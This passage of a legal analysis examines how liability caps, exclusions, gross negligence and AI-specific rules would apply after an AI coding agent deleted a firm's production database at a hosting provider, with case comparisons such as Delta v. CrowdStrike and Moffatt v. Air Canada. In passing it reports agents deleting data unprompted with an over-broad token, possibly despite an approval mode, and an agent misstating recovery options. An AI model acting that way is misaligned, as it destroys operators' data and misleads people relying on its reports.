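The clause would fit the deletion closely if PocketOS had chosen Run Everything, but poorly if somebody clicked "Run" on the request, because that click was a confirmation. Anysphere could still cite the next sentence, in which the user accepts all risks of executing "automatically generated code". Read alone, that sentence could cover a command the user approved, as long as auto-run was on for any other command. The more natural reading is that both sentences concern the same feature.

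The word "enabling" is also hard to apply if running commands in the sandbox was the default, because a user who never opened the settings did not enable anything in the ordinary sense. Users whom a pre-ticked box moved to Auto-review could make a similar argument and add that Anysphere promises to label the feature clearly. PocketOS's case would be even stronger if, as Crane wrote, the agent was in Plan Mode.

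These arguments may make little difference under the standard terms, because section 1.4 makes the user bear all risks of using any "Suggestion". The term is defined to include the AI's code, outputs and "other functions", which is broad enough to cover a command that a person approved. PocketOS's run mode matters a great deal in deciding who was at fault, but much less in deciding what the company can claim under these terms.

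Cursor's standard terms make the user responsible for evaluating and "bearing" the risks of suggestions. Anysphere's Master Services Agreement, which covers business customers, makes the customer responsible only for evaluating those risks. Its auto-run clause is otherwise the same. A business customer that approved a bad command therefore has a better argument that it did not agree to carry the whole loss.

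Anysphere also warrants to that customer that Cursor will perform substantially as its documentation describes, whereas under its standard terms it supplies the product "as is". If Plan Mode or an approval prompt failed, the business customer could claim breach of this warranty. Anysphere would reply that its documentation also described these protections as fallible.

### What Anysphere could still have to pay

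Section 15.2 of the standard terms limits Anysphere's liability for all claims combined to $100 or the fees from the previous six months, whichever is greater. The limit protects Anysphere and its affiliates, but the user's liability to them has no cap. Section 15.1 excludes indirect losses, including lost profits and goodwill.

The standard exclusion does not mention lost data, though "any other intangible loss" might cover it. The Master Services Agreement expressly excludes lost data, whether the loss is direct or indirect. But it also doubles the cap to twelve months' fees, which applies to both sides, and removes the cap for gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care. The exception for gross negligence is in the clause that sets the cap, not the clause that excludes lost data, so a customer that proved gross negligence might still find its main loss excluded.

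Railway drafted its exception more generously:

| | Cursor, standard terms | Cursor, business agreement | Railway, enterprise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost data | Not excluded by name | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cap | Six months' fees or $100 | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees |
| Whom the cap protects | Anysphere and its affiliates | Both sides | Both sides |
| Effect of gross negligence | Not mentioned | Removes the cap | Removes the cap and the exclusion |
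| Where to sue | Texas | Texas | California |

The business agreement also makes the customer responsible for backing up its data and frees Anysphere from liability for losing it. This clause probably does not cover a production database, because it concerns data that the customer puts into Cursor, and PocketOS's reservations were stored at Railway.

### Backups and lost data at Railway

Railway's enterprise agreement requires customers to back up whatever they store and not to treat Railway as the only place it exists. It does not specify where the backups should be. A firm that paid for Railway's scheduled backups could argue that it had made backups and that Railway's system deleted them along with the volume. The rule against relying on Railway alone weakens that argument, because it implies that customers should keep a copy elsewhere. PocketOS had a copy elsewhere, but it was three months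 old.

Railway's agreement excludes liability for the loss, interruption, delay or recovery of data, even if Railway could have foreseen the problem. "Delay" and "recovery" matter for PocketOS because its remaining losses came mostly from the weekend without its data. The agreement also excludes liability for lost business, lost revenue and the cost of replacement services. It caps other liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

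None of these limits applies to damage connected with fraud, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. PocketOS could cite the Railway employee who apparently knew of the danger before the deletion. If that knowledge made the lack of a delay grossly negligent, neither the cap nor the data exclusion would apply, assuming PocketOS had this agreement.

Railway also promises reasonable safeguards against accidental or unauthorised alteration of customers' data, but this promise is of little use after a deletion. If Railway breaks it, the customer's only remedy is to complain and then leave if Railway hasn't corrected the problem or offered an acceptable plan within 30 days. Railway fixed the API within days, well short of that limit.

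Railway also promises to try to keep its service available 99.5% of the time and gives credits when a defect causes it to fall short. Two days without service in a 30-day month would reduce availability to about 93%, which would earn the customer a credit for the whole month's fee. But Railway's service was running while PocketOS's records were missing, so the deletion might not count as downtime. The customer must ask for the credit within 72 hours of discovering the outage.

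Smaller plans have different terms. Railway's summary of its standard Terms of Service lists a cap on damages, a customer indemnity, arbitration and a ban on class actions, but it gives no amounts and refers readers to the full text for the binding terms. The twelve-month cap and the exception for gross negligence may not apply to a firm on a small plan. Railway's documentation now states that its databases come without a service-level agreement and tells customers who want one to contact sales. It also advises customers to practise restoring their backups.

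### Whether the agent was an authorised user

Railway's enterprise agreement makes the customer responsible for its "Authorized Users", the employees, consultants, contractors and "agents" it has authorised to use Railway on its behalf. In contracts, an agent usually means a person or company that acts for another. Railway's drafters were probably not thinking of software, although many Railway customers were using AI agents by January 2026.

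If PocketOS never gave the agent access, as Crane says, the agent may not have been an authorised user. PocketOS may still be responsible for the agent's actions, because the agreement makes the customer responsible for "all uses" of the service that result from access Railway provided, and Railway had issued the token to PocketOS. Customers must also make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised use, and Railway could argue that leaving an account token in an unrelated file fell short of that.

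PocketOS's best reply is that it meant the token only for managing domains, and that a customer can hardly prevent a use it doesn't know is possible. The agreement does not address this, because it treats access as something a customer either has or lacks and makes no provision for a token that can do more than the customer intended.

### Claims that the vendor can pass back

Cursor and Railway both promise to indemnify business customers against third-party claims that the vendors' products infringe intellectual property. This means the vendor covers what such a claim costs the customer. Neither vendor offers an indemnity for deleted data.

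The customer's promises to the vendors are broader. Under section 13 of the standard terms, a Cursor user must cover Anysphere's losses and legal fees arising from the user's misuse of the service, breach of the terms or violation of any law. The user must also cover claims that something they entered violated another person's rights, including privacy rights. If a rental firm sued Anysphere over the PocketOS deletion, Anysphere would have to fit the claim into one of these categories to make PocketOS cover it. Ordinary use under the default settings does not look like misuse. Using Run Everything might, since Anysphere told users never to choose it, but it would be odd for Anysphere to call that misuse while still offering the mode.

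The ban on sending Cursor specially regulated data, such as American health records and payment card data, is easier to break. If the agent at the dental software firm in the earlier example opened a table of patient records while looking into the full disk, those records could go to Cursor as part of the session and put the firm in breach. Under the business agreement, that breach would remove the cap on what the firm owes Anysphere.

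Railway's enterprise customers must cover other people's claims against Railway that result from the customer's negligence or from use the agreement does not authorise. The cap does not apply to this duty. The wording does not settle what happens if both companies were negligent, which is the most likely finding in a case like PocketOS.

Railway might also try to rely on a clause that limits customers to "internal use" of its platform. Read literally, the clause would forbid customers from using Railway to host an online service they sell to other businesses. A court would be unlikely to read it that way, because Railway exists to host such services.

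### Texas, California and the old arbitration clause

When PocketOS lost its data, Cursor's standard terms required individual arbitration, a private hearing before a neutral decision-maker, for most disputes. According to ConductAtlas' *Mandatory Arbitration and Class Action Waiver*, users could opt out by writing to the company within 30 days of accepting the terms. They could also take small disputes to small claims court.

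Since August, users have had to sue in Wichita County or Tarrant County, Texas. They have one year from the event to bring federal claims and two years to bring state-law claims, which would include most claims for negligence or breach of contract. They still cannot join a class action. Anysphere also applies the new choice of court to disputes about earlier conduct. If PocketOS kept using Cursor after 13 August, and so accepted the new terms, Anysphere could argue that a claim over the April deletion now belongs in Texas and that the deadline for a state-law claim is in April 2028. The business agreement is harder to interpret because it contains the same rule but also exempts disputes that arose before an update.

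Railway's enterprise agreement requires customers to sue in San Francisco, without a jury. A firm with that agreement and Cursor's terms would have to bring separate cases in two states over a single request. In each case, the vendor being sued could blame the other, which would not be in court.

### The model developer's position

Without a contract with Anthropic, an operator that uses Claude through Cursor cannot sue Anthropic for breach of contract. It would have to rely on general law, such as negligence.

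The missing contract also leaves Anthropic with less protection. Anysphere's business agreement extends its disclaimer of warranties to its model suppliers, but the liability cap and the exclusion of liability for lost data protect only the two parties and their affiliates. Nobody else has rights under the agreement, so Anthropic might not be able to enforce even the disclaimer. An operator that sued Anthropic would have a harder claim to prove, but Anysphere's cap would probably not limit the damages.

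SpaceX's purchase made SpaceXAI an affiliate of Anysphere, so SpaceXAI can rely on the business agreement's cap and exclusions, while Anthropic apparently cannot. An operator that switches from Claude to Grok within Cursor could therefore weaken its position against the model developer without knowing it.

A firm that buys Claude Code directly does have a contract with Anthropic. An extract in ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability* shows that Anthropic's terms exclude indirect losses for both sides, including lost profits and lost business, with some exceptions. The firm could therefore bring a claim against Anthropic, but not for much of what it would want to recover.

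### Caps at other vendors

Cursor's and Railway's liability limits are not unusually low. Windsurf, a rival coding tool, has the same limit of six months' fees or $100, according to ConductAtlas' *Aggregate Liability Cap*. The hosting company Fly.io limits its liability to three months' fees, as ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026. Replit has used a limit of twelve months' fees or $100, according to ConductAtlas. Lemkin had paid Replit about $800, so that formula would have limited his compensation to about $8 for each of the more than 100 hours he had worked.

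A small firm can compare these figures before it signs up, but the choice makes little difference. Suppose a firm pays $60 a month for its coding tool and $300 for hosting, and has done so for at least a year:

| Vendor and terms | Monthly fee | Most the vendor would owe under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, standard terms | $60 | $360 |
| Cursor, business agreement | $60 | $720 |
| Windsurf | $60 | $360 |
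| Railway, enterprise agreement | $300 | $3,600 |
| Fly.io | $300 | $900 |
| Replit, supplying both | $360 | $4,320 |

### How a $90,000 claim shrinks

Suppose the dental software firm pays these fees under Cursor's standard terms and Railway's enterprise agreement. Its agent deletes the production volume, the data can't be recovered, and the dental practices claim $90,000 from the firm. The two caps add up to $3,960, or 4.4% of the claim, so the firm would have to find the other $86,040 elsewhere.

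The firm may not recover even the $3,960, because a cap only limits what a vendor can owe. The firm must first prove that the vendor broke a promise or was negligent. Anysphere would answer that the firm accepted the risk of any command the agent ran, and Railway would answer that it received a valid token and that the firm should have kept its own backup.

The exclusions prevent the firm from recovering most of its losses. The practices want compensation for missed appointments and for staff time spent rebuilding their calendars, all of which resulted from lost data. Railway's agreement excludes such losses entirely, so the $3,600 cap would apply only to some other direct loss, which a deletion may not cause. The firm would therefore probably recover almost nothing from Railway unless it could prove gross negligence, in which case neither the exclusion nor the cap would apply and it could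 seek the full $90,000.

Collecting the money would also cost more than it is worth. A lawyer in Texas could charge the full $360 from Anysphere for an hour or two of work, and the claim against Railway would need a second lawyer in California.

The firm could also owe Railway money. Suppose one practice sues Railway directly, and Railway settles for $10,000 after spending $15,000 on lawyers. If Railway can show that the claim resulted from the firm's negligence, the firm owes it $25,000, more than six times the most the firm could recover under the two caps.

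## When a court might set a vendor's liability limit aside

Courts usually enforce liability limits between businesses, so an operator that sues its tool maker or host starts at a disadvantage. California law, which governs Railway's enterprise agreement, makes exceptions for fraud, intentional harm and gross negligence, and occasionally for very one-sided terms. An operator whose claim fits an exception may still lose under the economic loss rule, which blocks many negligence claims over purely financial harm.

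### Why courts usually enforce caps between businesses

A liability cap lets a vendor charge low prices even though it cannot estimate how much each customer could lose. A hosting company that earns $300 a month from a customer does not know whether the database holds test records or records the customer's whole business depends on. Without a cap, it would have to charge every customer for the risk of the worst case. Courts also assume that businesses can read their contracts, buy insurance or choose another supplier.

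*New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc* (Liu, 2025), a California Supreme Court decision, describes a typical example. In *Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems* (2012), a contract for a study of food disinfection equipment excluded lost profits and other knock-on losses. The appeal court upheld the exclusion against claims for breach of contract and ordinary negligence.

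California courts use six factors to decide whether a release for ordinary negligence affects the public interest, and they refuse to enforce it if it does. They have applied this test to a hospital's bylaws and a residential lease. It would be hard to argue that a contract selling a coding tool or hosting plan to a software company affects the public interest in the same way.

### Fraud and intentional harm

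Section 1668 of California's Civil Code bars contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud, for "willful injury to the person or property of another", or for breaking the law. Until 2025 it was less clear whether a contract could limit the damages for such conduct without excluding them altogether.

A limit on damages for willful injury is as invalid as a full release, even between businesses that negotiated it. A unanimous court settled this in a dispute between New England Country Foods, which sold barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's, and VanLaw, which it hired to make the sauce. New England Country Foods says VanLaw secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it to Trader Joe's directly, which ended the relationship. It sued for $6 million in lost profits and punitive damages, but its contract with VanLaw excluded both. The court did not decide whether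 the allegations were true.

Liu also made clear that a company can cap what it owes for deliberately breaking a contract, unless the breach also violates a duty that exists independently of the contract. A host that knowingly neglected a promise about backups might therefore keep its cap if the promise was the only source of its duty.

Nothing suggests that Anysphere or Railway meant to harm PocketOS. The agent chose to send the deletion request, but a court would look for intent among the people at Anysphere, who did not know about it. PocketOS would have to rely on gross negligence or misrepresentation instead.

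### Gross negligence and Railway's missing delay

In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the leading California case on gross negligence, a disabled girl drowned at a city summer camp after her mother had signed a form releasing the city from liability. The California Supreme Court ruled that such a release generally cannot cover gross negligence, which it defined as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct.

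That case involved a full release, and Liu's ruling on partial limits involved willful injury. However, Liu reads the earlier decisions as treating limits and releases alike, so a California court would probably refuse to apply a cap to gross negligence. This would matter most to customers whose terms make no exception for gross negligence, such as those on Cursor's standard terms. But disputes under Cursor's terms now go to Texas, where a court might apply different rules. In *Bombardier Aerospace v. SPEP Aircraft Holdings* (2019), the Texas Supreme Court enforced a waiver of punitive damages even though the buyers had proved fraud.

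Railway's enterprise agreement already lifts its liability limits for gross negligence, so a dispute under that agreement would be about whether the facts amount to gross negligence. PocketOS could point out that Railway delayed deletions in its dashboard but not in its API, and that an employee had apparently explained the danger to another customer who lost a production database. California law generally treats an employer as knowing what its staff learn at work and ought to pass on, so Cooper's surprise alone would not show that Railway was unaware of the danger.

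Railway would answer that it took some care. It documented API deletions as permanent, warned that deleting a volume deleted its backups, and kept the disaster backups that may have saved PocketOS's data. Many other cloud services also carry out a valid deletion request immediately. The other customer's loss came only 11 days before PocketOS's, so Railway had little time to change the API. However, it did change the API within days once Crane's post drew attention.

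Railway has the better argument. Leaving a known gap in the API for 11 days looks like ordinary negligence, because a company that took no care would not have had a copy to restore. That conclusion could change if Railway's internal records, which PocketOS would have to sue to see, showed that its engineers had discussed the missing delay for months and decided not to add one.

A jury might also see the case differently. Railway's agreement waives a jury trial, but the California Supreme Court ruled in *Grafton Partners v. Superior Court* (2005) that companies cannot enforce a jury waiver signed before the dispute began.

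PocketOS's own carelessness would reduce its compensation even if it won. In a negligence case, a California jury divides the fault between the parties and cuts the damages accordingly. Suppose the dental software firm in the earlier example proves gross negligence and a loss of $90,000, but the jury assigns the firm 60% of the fault for leaving a powerful token on a laptop and having no recent backup. The firm would recover $36,000, which is ten times its cap with Railway, but would have to cover the other $54,000 itself.

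### The economic loss rule

Even if a court sets the cap aside, the operator still needs grounds to sue. Under the economic loss rule, a business generally cannot sue for negligence over purely financial harm, with no injury to a person or damage to property. If the harm comes from a broken promise, the business has to sue under the contract, where the cap applies.

*Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022) shows how strict the rule is. Kwang Sheen had asked the bank to change the terms of his home loans, and he said he lost his house because it handled his applications carelessly. The California Supreme Court held that he could not sue for negligence, because his claim arose from the loan contract and the bank owed him no separate duty of care in handling his applications.

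PocketOS's position against Railway is similar. It lost working time and perhaps some revenue, and its contract with Railway covers storage, deletion and backups. A court could therefore accept that Railway was careless and still dismiss the negligence claim.

PocketOS could argue that deleting its database damaged valuable property. Courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose, and the argument would be stronger if PocketOS had not got its data back.

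PocketOS could also argue from the wording of Railway's contract that the exception for gross negligence would have little use if customers could never bring a gross negligence claim. Railway would reply that the exception still applies to a breach of contract committed with gross negligence. PocketOS would then need to identify a promise that Railway broke. The most relevant is Railway's promise to take reasonable safeguards against accidental alteration of data, but the only remedy it gives the customer is a right to leave.

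The rule also means that operators benefit less from Anthropic's lack of a liability cap. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover lost income from a gas company with which they had no relevant contract. Anthropic could cite that decision against an operator that used Claude through Cursor.

### Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike

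Delta Air Lines is trying to overcome both a liability cap and the economic loss rule in a lawsuit over faulty software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Delta says it lost more than $500 million. Its 2022 contract with CrowdStrike capped liability and excluded indirect losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to be in the single-digit millions, at most 2% of Delta's claimed losses.

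Delta sued in Georgia that October for breach of contract, adding claims such as gross negligence, fraud, product defect and computer trespass (Delta Air Lines, 2024). NBC Philadelphia reported that CrowdStrike called this an attempt to get around the contract.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta continue with two claims that matter for coding agents:

- **Gross negligence.** Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on one computer. Ellerbe also cited a public statement by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong".
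- **Computer trespass.** Delta said it had opted out of automatic updates, so CrowdStrike had no permission to install this one. Ellerbe found that Delta had sufficiently alleged that CrowdStrike knew its access was unauthorised.

Press reports disagree about who won. Transportation Today says Judge Ellerbe dismissed most of the case, but it counts claims Delta had already withdrawn, including product liability. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* also reports that Ellerbe dismissed the fraud claim. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a narrower fraud claim survived, in which Delta says CrowdStrike falsely promised not to put an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers. In the passages CRN quotes, Ellerbe rejected the claims about statements made before the 2022 contract and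 described what remained as more limited, which fits The Star's account.

Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule did not persuade Ellerbe, who wrote that both companies were "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have excluded the rule in their contract. According to TechRadar's *Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to go ahead after okay from Judge*, Delta argues that CrowdStrike broke duties that exist outside the contract, such as those under trespass law.

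The ruling decided only that Delta could win if it proved its allegations, not that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. The single-digit figure is the lawyer's prediction. Liu cites a 1988 Georgia appeal decision holding that a limit on liability for negligence does not cover wilful and wanton conduct. Delta may therefore have a better chance of escaping the cap if it can prove that CrowdStrike knowingly ignored Delta's choice about updates.

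In its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said that the two sides were still gathering evidence. It also reported $18.1 million in expenses that quarter for the outage and related matters, after expected insurance payments. No later ruling in the case had appeared by December 2026, more than two years after Delta sued. A firm with a few employees could not afford a dispute like this for long.

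### How far the comparison with a coding agent holds

Delta's trespass claim most resembles PocketOS's case if Crane is right that the agent was in Plan Mode, because PocketOS would then have told Cursor not to make changes without approval, much as Delta had declined automatic updates. California's Penal Code section 502 lets the owner of data sue someone who knowingly accesses a computer and deletes data without permission.

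But unlike CrowdStrike, which chose to send its update to Delta's computers, Anysphere did not choose to send anything to Railway. PocketOS had installed Cursor and given the agent a task, and the agent used PocketOS's own token. A fault in Plan Mode would point to negligence by Anysphere, but PocketOS would find it hard to prove that anyone at Anysphere knowingly accessed its data.

Delta's argument about testing is also harder to apply to Anysphere. If Delta is right, a test on one computer would have exposed CrowdStrike's error. But an agent may delete a database in one session and not in the next hundred, so Anysphere could have tested Cursor thoroughly and never seen this deletion. Railway is easier to compare with CrowdStrike, because deleting a test volume through its API would have shown that there was no delay. However, Railway's API worked as documented, while CrowdStrike's update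 crashed the computers it was meant to protect.

PocketOS has a statement similar to the "horribly wrong" one. Cooper first replied to Crane that the deletion should not have been possible. Railway could argue that Cooper wrote this before he knew what had happened, but PocketOS's lawyers would certainly quote him.

Both customers also face criticism for recovering slowly. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's slow recovery on its old computer systems and its refusal of help. Transportation Today reports that American and United were almost back to normal within three days, while Delta took five. Railway could similarly blame PocketOS's slow recovery on its three-month-old backup, though PocketOS could answer that it asked for help within minutes.

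### Advertised guardrails and backups

A vendor cannot use a cap to avoid responsibility for its own fraud. In *Klein v. Asgrow Seed* (1966), a company sold tomato seed as an early-maturing variety even though it knew late-maturing seed was mixed in. The buyers lost half a field of tomatoes. The warranty limited damages to the price of the seed, but the California appeal court held that the limit did not protect a seller who had knowingly misdescribed the seed.

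To win a similar claim, PocketOS would have to show that a vendor made a false statement of fact, that the vendor knew it was false or had no reasonable basis for it, and that PocketOS relied on it. Cursor's line about "Destructive Guardrails" is weak support for such a claim, because it was vague and other Cursor pages were more cautious. Crane quoted the line after the deletion, but he would need evidence that he had read it before.

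CrowdStrike's shareholders ran into similar problems when they accused the company of hiding how poorly it tested its software. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their lawsuit in January 2026, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). The judge found two statements about meeting government security requirements questionable, but ruled that the shareholders had not plausibly shown intent to defraud. Investors face stricter rules on alleging fraud than customers do, so PocketOS would not necessarily fail for the same reason. Still, the two questionable statements and the "back door" promise in Delta's case were specific, and general praise for a product's safety is much harder to prove false.

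PocketOS has a more specific claim about Plan Mode. If Anysphere knew that the bug reported in December 2025 was still there in April and kept telling users that Plan Mode would wait for approval, a court could treat that as misrepresentation. PocketOS would have to prove that Plan Mode was on and that the bug caused the deletion. Anysphere would probably reply that it had fixed the bug, or that somebody at PocketOS approved the command.

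The case against Railway over its backups is weaker. The word "backups" might suggest copies that would survive the loss of the original, but a customer who skipped Railway's warning would struggle to prove deception.

An otherwise good fraud claim can fail under the economic loss rule. In *Food Safety*, the court accepted that a liability limit does not cover fraud, but rejected the fraud claim because the customer had shown only a breach of contract. PocketOS would do better to argue that a false statement persuaded it to buy Cursor or trust Plan Mode than to argue that Cursor failed to perform as promised.

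### One-sided terms in California and Britain

A California court can also refuse to enforce a term it finds unconscionable. The customer has to show that it had little real choice or did not expect the term, and that the term is unreasonably harsh. The more serious one problem is, the less the customer needs to prove of the other.

Businesses can make this argument as well as consumers, though they rarely win. In *A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a farming company bought tomato-sorting equipment that could not keep up with its harvest. The appeal court refused to enforce the manufacturer's printed terms, which disclaimed its warranties and excluded liability for the lost crop. The farming company had not negotiated the terms and knew much less about the equipment than the manufacturer.

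PocketOS could make a similar argument against Cursor's standard terms, which cap what Anysphere owes but not what the user owes. PocketOS probably could not have negotiated those terms, and it would have faced the same cap if it had switched to Windsurf. Anysphere would answer that anyone could read the limits in its terms, that the subscription was cheap, and that a software company knows the value of a backup. Railway's enterprise agreement is harder to challenge because its cap applies to both sides and has an exception for gross negligence.

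British law gives a small business more protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that relies on a liability limit in its own standard terms generally has to show that the limit was reasonable when the parties made the contract. A court considers the parties' bargaining power and, where the limit is a fixed sum, whether the vendor could have paid more or bought insurance. In *St Albans City and District Council v. International Computers* (1996), the Court of Appeal agreed that a £100,000 cap was unreasonable for faulty tax software, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. Anysphere would struggle to defend a $100 minimum under that test, although a customer's failure to keep backups would still count against the customer.

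A British firm that signs Railway's enterprise agreement will usually not get this protection, because the agreement chooses California law. The Act overrides a choice of foreign law only in limited circumstances, such as when a company imposed it mainly to avoid the Act. An American host that uses its home state's law for every customer can easily give another reason for that choice.

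## What customers can claim when their data is lost

A car rental firm that loses its bookings has a contract only with the operator whose software it uses. Suing the operator for breach of contract is usually its best chance of compensation. Claims against the tool maker, the host or the model developer are much harder, and the EU's new product liability rules do not cover business customers. The people named in the lost records may have separate rights under data protection law.

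### What the operator promised

The customer has to show that the operator broke a promise. An operator that promised nightly backups but had only a three-month-old copy broke its promise, regardless of what the agent did. If the operator promised only to provide the service with reasonable care, a breach is easier to dispute, though the customer could point to a powerful token left on a developer's machine as evidence of carelessness. Blaming a supplier rarely helps the operator, because a company is still responsible for keeping its promises when it hires others to help.

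Many operators promise very little. BounceOS sells software for managing rental websites, so its customers resemble PocketOS's. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) offer the platform on an "as-available basis" and exclude liability for lost bookings, business interruption and outages at other providers. If PocketOS's contracts contained a similar clause, the rental firms could claim little unless a court refused to enforce it.

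The firms could argue that "lost bookings" means reservations nobody could make while the site was down, not existing reservations that were deleted. Courts tend to read an unclear clause against the company that wrote it, so the argument has some chance of succeeding. The exclusion for other providers' outages would not help PocketOS much, because Railway had no outage and the command came from PocketOS's own machine.

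Some contracts offer service credits, which are discounts on a later bill. These credits are usually tiny compared with the loss, and customers get them only if the service is down. PocketOS's software was running for part of the weekend with three months of bookings missing, so an automatic monitor could have recorded no outage during that time. If the contract makes credits the only remedy, a customer whose bookings are missing might get no compensation.

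### Proving the loss and keeping it down

A deletion can destroy the evidence a customer needs to prove its loss. A rental firm without its booking records cannot easily show how many people it turned away or what they would have paid. It would have to rely on payment histories and emails, or compare the affected period with similar ones. Recovering the data therefore helps both sides, because it reduces the loss and lets the customer prove the rest.

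The customer can claim lost profit but not lost revenue. A car rental firm that loses a booking, for example, saves the cost of cleaning the car and may rent it to somebody else. Courts also award only losses that the parties could have foreseen when they made the contract. This rule comes from the 1854 English case *Hadley v. Baxendale*, in which a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken shaft to be replaced. The mill's owners could not recover their lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill would stand idle. A company that sells booking software can't argue that such losses were unforeseeable, because it knows that its customers lose business when their bookings disappear.

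After the deletion, the customer has to take reasonable steps to limit its loss. The rental firms did this when they rebuilt their bookings by hand, and they could normally claim the cost of that work. A firm that closed for the weekend without trying to recover its bookings would have trouble claiming for every rental it missed.

The dental software firm from the earlier example has 40 customers. Suppose each practice missed 12 appointments that would have earned it $150 apiece after costs, and paid its staff $30 an hour for 15 extra hours to rebuild the calendar. Each practice claims $1,800 in lost profit and $450 in wages, for a total of $2,250. If five of the 12 patients came the following week and the dentist had room for them, the practice lost the profit on only seven appointments. Its claim falls to $1,500, and the total for all 40 practices falls from $90,000 to $60,000.

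### How the operator's own cap changes the result

If the practices prove the full $90,000 and their contracts don't limit the firm's liability, the firm has to pay all of it. Because its vendors cap their own liability, the firm can recover at most $3,960 from them and must bear at least $86,040 itself.

If the firm's own terms capped its liability, the practices would bear most of that loss. For example, if each practice pays $50 a month and the firm limits its liability to twelve months' fees, as Railway does in its enterprise agreement, no practice could recover more than $600. The table also shows the effect of excluding lost profits or any loss caused by missing data.

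| The firm's terms | Each practice recovers | The firm pays in total | The firm's cost after $3,960 from vendors | The practices' uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $2,250 | $90,000 | $86,040 | $0 |
| Cap of twelve months' fees | $600 | $24,000 | $20,040 | $66,000 |
| The same cap, and no lost profits | $450 | $18,000 | $14,040 | $72,000 |
| No liability for lost data | $0 | $0 | $0 | $90,000 |

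In the last row the firm owes its customers nothing, so it has no payment to pass on to its vendors.

Adding such a cap to its terms costs a small firm little more than a lawyer's advice, and the cap may determine whether the firm survives. But the practices had even less control over the deletion than the firm did. They could at most have exported or printed their calendars.

The practices can challenge the cap with the same arguments that an operator uses against its vendors. In California, they could claim that the firm was grossly negligent because it left an account token where an agent could read it and had no recent backup. They might have a stronger case than PocketOS would against Railway, because Railway had a copy to restore. In Britain, the firm would have to show that its limit was reasonable, and a $600 cap could be hard to defend when a practice depends on the records every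 day.

Even with a judgment, the practices can collect only what the firm can pay. A two-person company may not have $86,040, and if it closes, the practices will share whatever is left with its other creditors. A practice that has to choose between a modest settlement and bankrupting its supplier may prefer the settlement, particularly if the supplier still holds its data.

### Why "the AI did it" is a poor defence

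Courts have long treated software as a tool of whoever uses it. The dental firm, for example, cannot avoid responsibility for a faulty script by arguing that the script ran by itself. An operator might argue that it should not have to pay for something its agent did unprompted, and Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion could support this, since nobody asked the agent to delete anything. But an agent that chooses its own commands is still running on the operator's behalf.

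The best-known ruling on this point concerns a refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said travellers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after the trip. The airline refused to pay, and Moffatt took the dispute to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

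In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

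The ruling is a modest precedent. It did not come from a court (Business Law Today), and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as a small step from older cases about pre-programmed tools. The ruling did not make Air Canada liable for every mistake its chatbot might make. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so carelessness was still part of the claim. A customer who sues an operator for negligence would likewise have to show what the operator did wrong, such as giving the agent too much access.

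Among the deletions, the closest parallel to Moffatt's case is the one in which Replit's agent told Lemkin something false about recovery. If he had relied on that statement, he could have made much the same argument as Moffatt, even though Replit's guide was correct. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

Air Canada also lost because of how it handled the evidence. It relied on a clause in its contract but did not produce the clause, so Rivers rejected that defence. It gave no figure for the bereavement fare, and Rivers inferred that any evidence it had would not have helped its case. An operator that relies on a cap should be able to produce the terms its customer accepted. If it withholds the agent's session log without a good reason, a court may infer that the log would not help its case. Air Canada also could not deduct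 a $200 coupon from the award, because Moffatt had not accepted it. An operator that offers service credits as goodwill could likewise be unable to deduct them if the customer has not accepted them.

### What AB 316 forbids and allows

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the Civil Code as section 1714.46. It took effect on 1 January 2026, almost four months before the PocketOS deletion.

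In a case like PocketOS, the section would stop the operator, the tool maker and the model developer from using that defence. Railway did not develop, modify or use the agent, so the section probably would not apply to it. Railway would not need the defence anyway, because it would blame its customer.

Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It does not create a new right to compensation, and the customer still has to prove a breach of contract or negligence. A defendant also keeps every other defence, including evidence on three points that would matter after a deletion:

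- **Causation.** Anysphere could argue that the data would have survived if Railway had delayed the deletion, or that the operator had turned off the check that would have stopped it.
- **Foreseeability.** An operator could argue that no reasonable firm would have expected a token for managing domains to delete a database.
- **Other parties' fault.** Each company could give evidence that the others were careless.

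Defendants may not argue that the agent acted on its own, but their lawyers can easily recast this as the permitted argument that nobody could have expected the agent to delete the data. That foreseeability argument is much easier to disprove, because a customer can point to the earlier deletions at Replit and DataTalks.Club.

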